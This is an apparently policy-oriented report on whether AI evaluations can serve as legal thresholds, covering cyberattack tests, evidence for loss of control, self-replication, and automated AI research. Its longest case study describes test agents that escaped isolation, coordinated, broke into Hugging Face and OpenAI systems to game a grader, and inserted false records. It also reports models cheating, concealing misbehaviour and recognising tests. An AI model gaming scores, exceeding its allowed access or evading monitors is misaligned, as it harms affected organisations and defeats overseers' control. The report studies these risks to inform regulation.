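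Crossing the threshold delayed Astra's release and restricted access to its full abilities, but did not prevent the release. After the August announcement, OpenAI paused internal Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions whenever it worked as an agent. It planned to offer Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a small group of testers at release, then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It also trained the model to refuse more requests. In tests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

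That is a large improvement, but a persistent user can try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, however. OpenAI also has other safeguards, such as closer monitoring of accounts it considers risky, and it judged that these were enough together with the refusals.

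### What attackers have done so far

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. The company estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The campaign took place months before any model finished The Last Ones alone. People chose the targets and made the key decisions, so the hackers didn't need a fully autonomous model. A threshold that requires full autonomy may therefore be reached too late for attacks in which people and models work together. AISI didn't measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker.

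The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. It received more reports of them in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of the increase may be because victims have learned to look for AI. The attackers combine cheap open models, or access bought from illegal resellers, with software that lets a model operate hacking tools. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting only familiar weaknesses and that their tools gave them no abilities an ordinary attacker would lack.

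Several governments believe they were among the victims. Canada said attackers had apparently used AI-powered tools on its networks, according to Daily Sabah's *Canada says govt networks likely hit by AI-powered cyberattacks*. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions took online services down after an attack in late November, though it continued to pay pensions and benefits. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, reported that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, confirmed the attack was "AI-enabled" but didn't describe what the AI had done. Other official statements inferred the use of AI from the attack's speed and nature. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that this inference is not a completed forensic finding. Until investigators publish forensic findings, the case is weak evidence about what AI can do.

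The tests and the incidents mostly involve different models and targets. AISI tested the best models, without safeguards, against a well-secured network. The NCSC's cases involve weaker, cheaper models and victims who had left known weaknesses open. Few attackers have had unrestricted use of the best models, so the incidents don't show whether AI can defeat strong defences in the real world. The reported damage is also far below the $100 billion threshold in several proposed definitions of catastrophe.

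The difference may not last. Haigh, describing AISI's work, said open models trail the leading ones by four to six months, and he expects them to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. If these estimates are right, restricting a model like Astra or Mythos Preview gives defenders some months to prepare before attackers can get similar help elsewhere.

### Does the same ability help defenders more?

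Defenders already use AI to look for flaws in their own systems. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that the NCSC's Project DROMOS pilot used leading AI models to search government software and found hundreds of potential flaws. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* quotes the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, who blames the expected rise in incidents on weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long, rather than on new kinds of attack. If he is right, defenders could prevent much of the harm with existing methods, and AI could help them apply those methods faster.

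This is a serious objection to treating a high score as a measure of danger. The objection is weaker for biological weapons, because nobody can repair the human body the way a programmer repairs software. Restrictions can also hinder defenders. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow or block some legitimate defensive work at first.

But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone installs the repair. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers need 30 days to exploit a newly published flaw and a company needs 20 days to install the repair. The company has 10 days to spare. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days and the company's to 5, the company is exposed for 3 days, even though both sides are much faster. If it could install repairs within a day, it would be safe again. The model's ability is the same in both cases, so no test of the model can show which side gains. That depends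 on how well organisations maintain their systems, and the NCSC now tells them to fix flaws within hours. Some old systems can't be repaired, and the agency advises replacing them or taking them offline.

The objection weakens the case for banning capable models more than the case for controlling who gets them first. If defenders can use a model for several months before attackers have anything similar, they can find and fix flaws in that time. Defenders lose that time if the model is released to everyone at once.

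### What a law could require on this evidence

There is a strong case for requiring developers to let outsiders test a model's hacking ability, with safeguards off, before its release. The tests are cheap to run once somebody has built the range. A successful attack on Zero Energy cost a few hundred dollars in computation, far less than the laboratory trial with novices. The requirement should also cover major updates, since AISI's view of Mythos Preview changed within a month when it received a newer version. Testers would need strict containment. AISI explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents in one of them acted against real people, and resumed most testing only after tightening its controls.

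Legislators shouldn't write a particular test into the statute. Zero Energy took five months to build, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt. A law could describe the ability and let an agency replace the tests as models improve. The description would have to be more exact than OpenAI's, such as "takes control of a network that meets a stated security standard, without human guidance, in at least half of twenty attempts". The agency would also need ranges with active defenders, and trials that measure how much a model helps a human attacker.

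The evidence also supports requiring safeguards and staged access for a model that crosses such a threshold. OpenAI has shown that a company can restrict advanced hacking help while selling access to a model's other capabilities, so these requirements need not keep the whole product off the market. For an open model at Astra's level, delaying release so that defenders can use it first would be easier to justify than a permanent ban, because the net effect of release on security is uncertain and rivals may soon release the weights of similar models.

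Britain's planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services, data centres and IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If follow-up reports also had to state what investigators learned about the attackers' use of AI, regulators could check whether the abilities AISI sees in its simulations appear in real attacks.

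## Do tests show that AI systems could escape human control?

In the cyber tests, people told the models to attack. The fear about loss of control is that a system would do harm that nobody asked for. Of the risks that testers study, this one is most closely linked to extinction, because the people who would have to limit the damage would no longer control the system causing it. It is also the hardest to test, because a fully realistic test could let the system escape, and a model that behaves well under test may behave differently elsewhere.

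The usual argument for the danger is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power and access, and that no system can pursue its goal after people have switched it off. A capable system with a goal that its developers didn't intend might therefore gather resources and resist shutdown, even without malice. In 2021 Turner and colleagues proved a version of this for ideal learning agents, showing that for most of the goals such an agent could have, its best strategy is to keep many options open. Real models aren't ideal agents, so only experiments can show whether they behave this way.

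### Eight properties and 19 studies

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, judged how well 19 experimental studies support the argument. From published threat models they drew eight properties that could help a system escape control. Three of them then scored each study on three kinds of validity:

- Construct validity is whether the study measures the property it claims to measure.
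- Content validity is whether it covers all the important aspects of that property.
- External validity is whether the result holds outside the test, in real use.

The possible scores were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient", and the majority decided. Some studies covered several properties, which made 25 sets of scores. A single "insufficient" made a study's evidence speculative. Otherwise, two or more "reasonable" scores made the property "highly plausible", or "highly implausible" if the study had found evidence against it. Anything less made it "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible". The verdict on each property followed the balance of the studies. Uuk and colleagues also worked out how the verdicts would change if the scoring were stricter or more lenient:

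| Property | What it means | Studies | Verdict | Stricter / more lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning, using tools and pursuing goals with little help | 3 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative / highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making copies of itself and keeping them running | 1 for, 1 against | Speculative | Speculative / weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Learning a goal that fits the training but causes unwanted behaviour elsewhere | 1 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative / weakly plausible |
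| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative / weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend | 2 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative / weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative / weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Using knowledge of itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is in a test | 3 for, 3 against | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible / weakly plausible |
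| Strategic deception | Giving people false beliefs to bring about some other result | 6 for, 1 against | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible / highly plausible |

They rated the overall evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible". The most widespread weakness was external validity. No study scored "reasonable" on it for any property, and 24 of the 25 scores were "proceed with caution", while the other was "insufficient". Only one study scored "reasonable" on both of the other kinds of validity, and it found evidence against situational awareness. Under the rules, a property can also be rated "highly plausible" without good external validity, so even with that rating, a legislator would be unsure whether the property appears in ordinary use.

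The broadest evidence is for deception. In several experiments, models misled people about their aims or abilities, but mostly in artificial situations where the researchers' instructions had pushed them towards a goal. These results show that a model can behave deceptively, but not that it would do so without such instructions. Summerfield and colleagues, cited by Uuk and colleagues, warn that researchers may be wrongly attributing human-like strategy to the models, and compare the field to 1970s research on whether apes could learn language.

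### A grade for the evidence, not a probability

"Weakly plausible" means that some evidence points towards the danger but has serious limitations. Uuk and colleagues stress that the phrase isn't a probability, so a legislator who read it as "unlikely" would misunderstand it. They also decline to combine the eight verdicts into an estimate for loss of control, because nobody has a tested model of how the properties interact. To illustrate how much the interaction could matter, suppose each property had a 50% chance of appearing in some future system. If the properties were independent, all eight would appear together about 0.4% of the time. If they tended to arise together, the figure could be close to 50%.

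The grades also depend on who gives them. All three raters agreed on 60% of the 75 scores. A standard measure of agreement beyond chance gave 0.24, where 1 is perfect, and a measure designed for lopsided ratings gave 0.67. The two differ so much because 79% of the ratings were "proceed with caution", which makes it hard to separate real agreement from chance. Because most ratings fall in the middle, the scale is also of limited use to a regulator deciding which property to prioritize.

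All three raters are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. They chose studies partly for their influence, and influential studies tend to report striking results. Both facts would tend to push the verdict towards danger, so the modest verdict is more credible.

The verdict may now be too low because its evidence is old. Uuk and colleagues stopped searching for studies in August 2025 and covered models released up to the middle of that year. The models that later broke into the hardened Zero Energy network did not exist yet. A finding that mid-2025 models lacked some property is weak evidence that late-2026 models lack it too.

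### Should every risk face the same standard of proof?

Uuk and colleagues argue that regulators shouldn't apply the same standard of evidence to every risk. Researchers can safely let a model attack a simulated network, but they can't responsibly let one try to escape onto the real internet and spread. Tests of the most dangerous properties may therefore never have good external validity. A regulator who applied one standard to every risk would rank loss of control below risks with simpler causes, even if the danger were the same.

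The premise is sound, but people could use the conclusion to defend any fear that nobody can test. A regulator would need a way to distinguish a real danger that is hard to study from one that doesn't exist. It could partly do this by demanding whatever evidence responsible research could produce. Researchers can try more models, vary the prompts and check whether a model has memorised the test, all without risking an escape. Several of the 19 studies fell short on these points, so better studies could fix part of the weakness in the evidence.

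Whether the lower standard is enough also depends on what it would be used to justify. Uuk and colleagues recommend independent testing, incident reporting and more realistic test environments, and they warn regulators not to take resources away from risks with stronger evidence. The recommended measures are mostly inexpensive and produce information, and the break-even arithmetic supports such measures even when the evidence is thin. A long delay or a ban would need stronger evidence than a finding of "weakly plausible".

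### Can a model copy itself?

In 2024, scientists proposed five red lines for AI, including that no system should copy itself without explicit human approval. A system with copies running outside its developer's computers would be much harder to switch off, so self-replication is an obvious candidate for a threshold.

The UK's AI Security Institute tests the parts of self-replication separately, using a set of tasks called RepliBench. The parts include obtaining resources such as computing power, copying the model's weights from where they are stored, starting the copy on another machine and keeping it running. A model that fails a necessary part can't replicate by that route, but one that passes every part might still be unable to link them together. In the 2025 results that Uuk and colleagues assessed, the models fell short of what replication would require.

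Pan and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion the same year. They tested fewer, more complete scenarios and reported that AI systems had replicated without human help. Uuk and colleagues gave the two studies identical validity scores and left their verdict at "speculative" because the findings conflicted.

The conflict is partly about what "replicate" means. Neither study showed a model keeping copies alive in realistic conditions, where it would have to acquire resources, avoid detection and find more computing power by itself. If a law used only the phrase "can replicate itself", one laboratory could place a generation of models above the threshold while another placed it below. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) proposed two scales, one for whether a model can make a working copy and one for whether replication persists across different computing environments. A usable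 threshold would need both scales, and would also have to state how well the developer had protected the weights in the test and how long the copy had to survive.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Automated AI research is the ability on Karnofsky's list most closely tied to the fear of extinction. A threshold for it has to measure the output of a whole company, and the figures so far come from the companies themselves.

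Anthropic uses a demanding threshold, which is a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress that is attributable to AI. In September 2026 it judged that its models had not met this. Nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI, so the company has to estimate it, and the estimate decides whether the model crosses the threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's rate of progress doubles in two years while it buys far more computing power. If the extra computing power would have raised the rate by half without AI, then AI accounts for a factor of only 1.33, because 1.5 × 1.33 is about 2. If the extra computing power would have made no difference, AI accounts for the whole doubling.

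Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The figure for August 2026 was 26%, up from under 1% in February. This is easier to follow over time, but it measures a share of the work instead of its speed. A simple calculation connects the two. If AI did a share s of a fixed amount of work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would go faster by a factor of

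1 / (1 − s)

With s at 26%, that is about 1.35, and a doubling would require a share of 50%. On this generous assumption, the index is consistent with Anthropic's judgement that it had not reached a doubling. But the calculation leaves out any useful work that people would never have had time for, and it treats all tasks as equally important. The model might lead the easy quarter of the work while the hard part still limits how fast the whole gets done.

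OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work. According to Help Net Security, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. A system that needs this much supervision could still save researchers a lot of time, but the announcement is poor evidence that AI can do research on its own.

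None of these figures would make a good legal trigger in its present form. The company chooses the definition, holds the records and decides when to publish. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much work Claude led, so a flaw in those models could distort both the work and the rating. A high figure may impress investors today, but if it triggered an expensive legal duty, the company would have a reason to lower it and could do so by reclassifying work as led by people. Outside tests, such as METR's measure of the length of tasks models can complete, avoid some of these problems, but they can't show how much faster a particular company is progressing.

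A law could still use the companies' figures if it required the companies to keep the underlying records, apply the same definition every year and let an auditor rate a random sample of the work. If the auditor's ratings differed widely from a company's, a regulator would know not to rely much on the index.

### The July breach

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, in environments isolated from the internet, and had reduced their safeguards to see what they could do. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate with each other. Within a week they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

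These figures come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and used about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote, including the reasoning they wrote out as they worked. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

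According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and login credentials. They then gained full control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network before a security alert on 19 July led the company to discover them. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

In the records that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, since the instructions told each agent to use only one specified flaw. One of them reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These records contradict early accounts, which suggested that the agents hardly understood what they were doing. Fortune (2026), for example, reported in July that the models may not even have considered their work cheating. One agent refused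 to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of some private data, but such objections rarely changed what the agents did. A search of the records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

Other companies and testers, including AISI, have had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, and OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had probed US government websites. METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

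### Dangerous aims, poor containment or the pursuit of a score?

The best-supported explanation of the July breach is that the agents were trying to get a passing mark. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several motives:

| Motive that appeared in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
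| Learning about, or getting access to, the program that marked the test | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most of the agents' tasks may have had no legitimate solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents had already worked out the correct answers by cheating, but they kept going because they had read the published description of the test and concluded that the marking program would also check how they got the answers. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

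The agents had apparently learned to put the score ahead of their instructions. Describing this as an over-literal pursuit of a score is only partly right, because an agent that took its instructions literally would have stopped at the one permitted flaw. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training then reinforced them.

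The agents got out because they were poorly contained. OpenAI's monitoring missed them for more than a week, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, though Wijk and colleagues think the filters for dangerous cyber requests would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions. Stronger containment would probably have prevented this breach, but it wouldn't have changed what the agents tried to do. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

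The evidence of dangerous aims is weaker but not negligible. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to deceive people. But in about 7% of the records, agents had inserted false entries while developing ways to fool the marking program, and the same techniques could mislead a human investigator. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn something, and some collected access and credentials because these might help the group. This behavior doesn't fit an agent that cares only about its own score. It may have come from training in teamwork, or from agents treating one another's messages as instructions.

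The agents' week of break-ins resembles what the theoretical argument predicts, which is that a system will gather resources because they help with almost any goal. The agents had the trivial goal of passing a test, and nothing suggests that they sought power for its own sake, but the argument doesn't require that they did. If such a goal was enough to lead to break-ins, legislators can't take much reassurance from a system's aims being harmless.

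These findings call for some caution. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found errors in its work and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They had no time to check the 100 classifications in detail. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and agreed on its questions with the investigators. The investigators could not run the research model.

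OpenAI could not reliably predict or steer its agents for several days, which counts as loss of control under the definition Uuk and colleagues use. They also cite a scale that separates "bounded" loss of control, which is severe but people can end, from "strict" loss of control, which is severe and hard to end. The July breach was at most bounded, since OpenAI was able to start shutting the agents down once it noticed them.

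### Is an incident a better trigger than a test?

The July breach provides evidence that all 19 studies lacked, because no researcher wrote it as a scenario or prompted the agents to escape. Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents, working as a group, reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, however long it ran. A typical capability test would miss this because it scores one agent working alone. The agents also reasoned elaborately, though mistakenly, about how OpenAI would grade them, which is a reason to doubt that the "weakly implausible" verdict on situational awareness still holds for newer models.

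The breach is weaker evidence about everyday products because it happened with reduced safeguards, impossible tasks and unusually large amounts of computing power. But a company testing its next model may well recreate those conditions, and an escape would matter most on the company's own research computers. So the breach supports rules for testing and internal use more directly than rules for release.

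If an incident is what triggers legal duties, those duties begin only after someone has been harmed. That is acceptable for a breach that engineers can repair, but useless when the harm is irreversible. Uuk and colleagues add that people might not even detect the worst cases, or be able to trace them to an AI system. Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13, six days before OpenAI's alert, so a reporting duty that fell only on developers would have depended on OpenAI, which noticed last.

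Counts of incidents are also hard to interpret. METR's 44 cases show that the problem isn't confined to one company, but nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how many times agents ran. A company that looks harder will also find more incidents. If each discovery brought a penalty, careful companies would be penalized most, and the others would have a reason not to look. Even voluntary investigations face this pressure. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

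A law could avoid part of the problem by acting on near misses. An agent at OpenAI left a note for other agents on 12 May, and another gained forbidden internet access on 26 May. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May, but the managers who handled a related outage in July did not know how significant the behaviour was. If the law had required developers to report any case in which an agent got past the limits of its test environment, whether or not it did damage, the duty would have applied more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. These reports would be frequent, so the first consequence should be light, such as requiring the developer to explain the incident to the regulator and fix the fault before the tests resume.

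More serious incidents could lead to an investigation with legal powers. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. Wijk and colleagues could do neither for the main model in July, and their remit did not cover how its behaviour had arisen in training. Without that access, a regulator can establish what the agents did, but not whether the next model has learned to do the same. The regulator would then have to return to testing, for instance by giving the repaired model impossible tasks in a sealed environment and checking whether it stops.

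## Can a threshold be validated for a harm that has never happened?

A regulator who runs such a test on a repaired model still has to decide how much to trust a pass. In most fields, people decide this by comparing scores with later outcomes. A university can check whether students with higher entrance marks did better in their degrees, and a bank can count how many borrowers with a given credit score failed to repay. These comparisons need many cases, including plenty that ended badly.

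No AI model has caused a catastrophe, so high and low scores on tests of dangerous abilities have so far been followed by the same outcome. If a developer adds safeguards after a high score and no attack follows, the safeguards may have prevented one, or the score may have been a false alarm. Nobody can therefore validate an extinction threshold by comparing scores with outcomes, but testers can check many of the steps between a model's score and the conclusion a regulator draws from it.

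### What a score can fail to measure

Psychologists face a milder version of this problem because they cannot observe intelligence or personality traits directly. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, recommends borrowing their methods, which distinguish a test score from the ability behind it and require evidence connecting the two.

Construct validity can fail in crude ways. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of ten popular tests for AI agents. In one test, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks, so those passes can't have measured skill at booking flights.

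Even a precise measurement can miss progress in AI. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, to inform shared safety standards. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own figures hardly differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Most of the progress in between came from later stages of training, which perplexity doesn't capture, so a threshold based on perplexity alone would have missed it.

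A test lacks content validity when it leaves out an important part of the ability or risk it is meant to measure. Caban cites an analysis that matched 194,955 benchmark questions to the model capabilities and tendencies that matter under the European Union's AI Act. The tendency to hallucinate accounted for 61.6% of the relevant coverage, and reliability for another 31.2%. No question covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Specialist evals such as RepliBench cover some of these capabilities, but a developer could publish its scores on every benchmark in that analysis without revealing anything about loss of control.

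External validity, or whether a result holds outside the test, was a weakness of AISI's simulated networks, which had nobody watching for intruders.

A score has predictive validity if it forecasts a later outcome. A plausible proxy can fail this test, as one did in medicine. In the 1980s doctors gave certain drugs to heart-attack survivors with irregular heartbeats, because irregular beats were a known warning sign and the drugs suppressed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs with a placebo. By 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of the 743 on the placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats but more than doubled the death rate. Researchers learned this by counting deaths, and a regulator of extinction risk can't make that check.

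### What must be true before a pass counts as evidence of safety

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list what testers have to assume before they can conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. For a model that already exists, they give three assumptions, and think each is easier to justify for misuse by people than for a system acting on its own:

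| Assumption | When the danger is misuse | When the danger is the system itself |
|---|---|---|
| Testers have considered every relevant route to harm | May be justifiable, though harder if the attacker could be a state | Much harder, because a system may notice routes that people miss |
| A model that fails the proxy test would also fail the dangerous task | May be justifiable if testers understand the routes as well as attackers do | No clear way to justify it |
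| Testers have drawn out the model's abilities | May be justifiable if testers have more access to the model than users do | No clear way to justify it |

Testers assessing the risk of misuse only have to get more out of a model than attackers could. They can take a version without safety training and train it further, while the public gets a monitored product. To assess the risk from a system acting on its own, testers have to find the real limit of its abilities, and they have no human attacker to use as a benchmark.

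Developers also use tests of today's models to decide whether it is safe to train the next one. They look for precursors, which are lesser abilities that ought to appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart think such a forecast needs seven assumptions:

- Testers have considered every route to harm that the next models could use.
- The proxy tests are a good measure of the precursors.
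- The dangerous ability can't develop without the precursors.
- Testers have drawn out the precursors fully.
- Models need so much more computation to reach the dangerous ability than the precursor that testers will notice the precursor in time.
- Somebody is tracking everything that makes models more capable, including data and training methods.
- Forecasts based on all this are accurate.

Tracking the inputs seems feasible if developers are required to report honestly. But it seems nobody can yet show that a precursor must appear before the harm, or that it would appear early enough to leave time to act. Forecasters also have no track record of predicting this kind of harm to judge them by.

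The number of these assumptions a regulator needs depends on the decision. Testers can show that a model has an ability with one genuine success, without any of the assumptions about elicitation or coverage. A developer that releases a model because it lacks the ability needs all three assumptions about existing models. If it goes ahead with a more powerful model based on today's tests, it needs all seven about future models. A regulator should therefore find it easier to defend imposing a duty after a model demonstrates an ability than granting permission because tests didn't find one.

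Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts. They say a law based on evals should halt development if a test reveals an unacceptable danger or if the justification is inadequate. Since they believe several of the assumptions can't be justified today, a strict version of their rule would stop much of the work on advanced AI regardless of the test results. Their institute favours a halt, but a legislature that wanted one would have to defend it as a halt, including its drawbacks, and couldn't present it as a rule about testing. The duty to publish the assumptions is useful without the rest of the rule. It takes little work, and a court could see exactly which claim a developer's safety case depends on.

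### How many clean runs are enough?

Even if every assumption holds, a model may fail a test by luck. Suppose it succeeds with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest success rate that is still compatible with n failures, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the value of p that makes this chance equal to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n when n is large

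| Runs, all of them failures | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

METR runs each task six times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. That is reasonable for an average over many tasks, but six failures are weak evidence about any one task. A short series that includes successes is hardly more precise. AISI's three successes in ten attempts gave a range of about 7% to 65% for the success rate.

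Whether testers can afford 3,000 runs depends on the harm. Attacks on the Zero Energy network would cost about $500,000 at $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks. A laboratory trial with 3,000 novices would cost about $37 million at the per-person cost of the trial by Hong and colleagues. Even a bound of 0.1% may not be reassuring once a model is public, because it allows up to 1,000 successes in a million attempts.

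Repeating one task doesn't show how a model would do on others. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A tester who chose only one of the tasks it always failed could record 3,000 failures in a row and still badly underestimate the model's ability. Spreading a fixed number of runs over many tasks is usually better than repeating one.

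Researchers often don't report this uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A law that uses scores should require each score to be reported with the number of runs and the range of success rates consistent with those runs.

### Choosing between false alarms and misses

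A legislator can't avoid errors altogether, but can decide which kind to risk. Suppose the law sets its threshold at a 10% success rate. A miss is a model at that rate that escapes the duty, and a false alarm is a much weaker model, with a true rate of 1%, that triggers it:

| What triggers the duty | Chance of a miss | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any success in 20 runs | 12% | 18% |
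| At least 2 successes in 20 runs | 39% | 2% |
| At least 3 successes in 20 runs | 68% | 0.1% |
| At least 4 successes in 100 runs | 0.8% | 2% |

With 20 runs, a stricter trigger reduces false alarms but lets more of the dangerous models through. Requiring several successes would miss two in three of the models the law is meant to catch. With 100 runs, both false alarms and missed models become rare.

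The choice of row should depend on the legal consequence. If the duty is to report the result or test further, a false alarm wastes some time and money, so any success should be enough to trigger it. If the duty is to keep a product off the market, a false alarm is expensive, and the developer can fairly ask for the longer series first. A law could combine the two, so that one success in 20 runs triggers temporary safeguards and another 80 runs, and release depends on the results of all 100.

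The same choice arises when the uncertainty does not come from the number of runs. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is AI doubling the company's pace of progress, and in September 2026 Anthropic judged that this had not yet happened. METR then examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and said that this share was also very uncertain.

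If 80% of the extra speed comes from AI, the central estimate implies that AI makes progress about 1.8 times as fast, with a range of roughly 1.2 to 2.6 that includes the threshold of 2. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company appeared to have crossed its threshold already. Her judgement and the opposite one are both defensible, because the policy doesn't specify how much certainty is required. If a law required the developer to show that the top of the range was below 2, the duty would apply now, but if the regulator had to show that the bottom was above 2, it wouldn't apply until much later.

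Outsiders can't narrow the range themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Weak elicitation, wary models and worn-out tests

METR first tries to get a model's best performance on a small set of practice tasks. Its staff choose the software around the model and fix faults unrelated to its ability. They then measure the model on a larger, separate set of tasks, which prevents them from adjusting the software to suit the tasks that count. The process takes at least one to two weeks, and METR can't tell from it how much better another team would have done. A regulator could find out by giving the same model to a rival team and paying that team for any improvement. If the rival team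 doubled the success rate within a week, nobody should treat the first result as the most the model can do.

Some models also appear to recognise when they are being tested. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and observed that the model had considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use might hold back an ability or behave better than usual, in which case its score would reflect only its behaviour under test.

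This also makes good behaviour harder to interpret. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, often quite openly, and METR was somewhat reassured that people had caught it. If a later model shows much less of this, its developers may have fixed the problem, or the model may have learned to hide it. METR thinks an ordinary pre-release test can't tell which, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems. A clean result on a test of a model's tendencies is therefore weaker evidence than the table of clean runs suggests.

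Test scores can also be unreliable. A model may have memorised the answers, and Kearns notes that changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift scores drastically. Testers can check for both problems by writing new questions of the same kind, as OpenAI did when it used recent software flaws to test GPT-6 Astra.

Old tests also stop separating strong models from stronger ones, a problem researchers call saturation. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks were rated as having high or very high saturation. If every new model scores 97% or 98%, the test can still show that a model has passed the threshold, but not by how much. That is tolerable for a law with one threshold, but if a law has a buffer and then a more serious limit above it, regulators would need a harder test before models saturated the old one.

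### One model, three measurements

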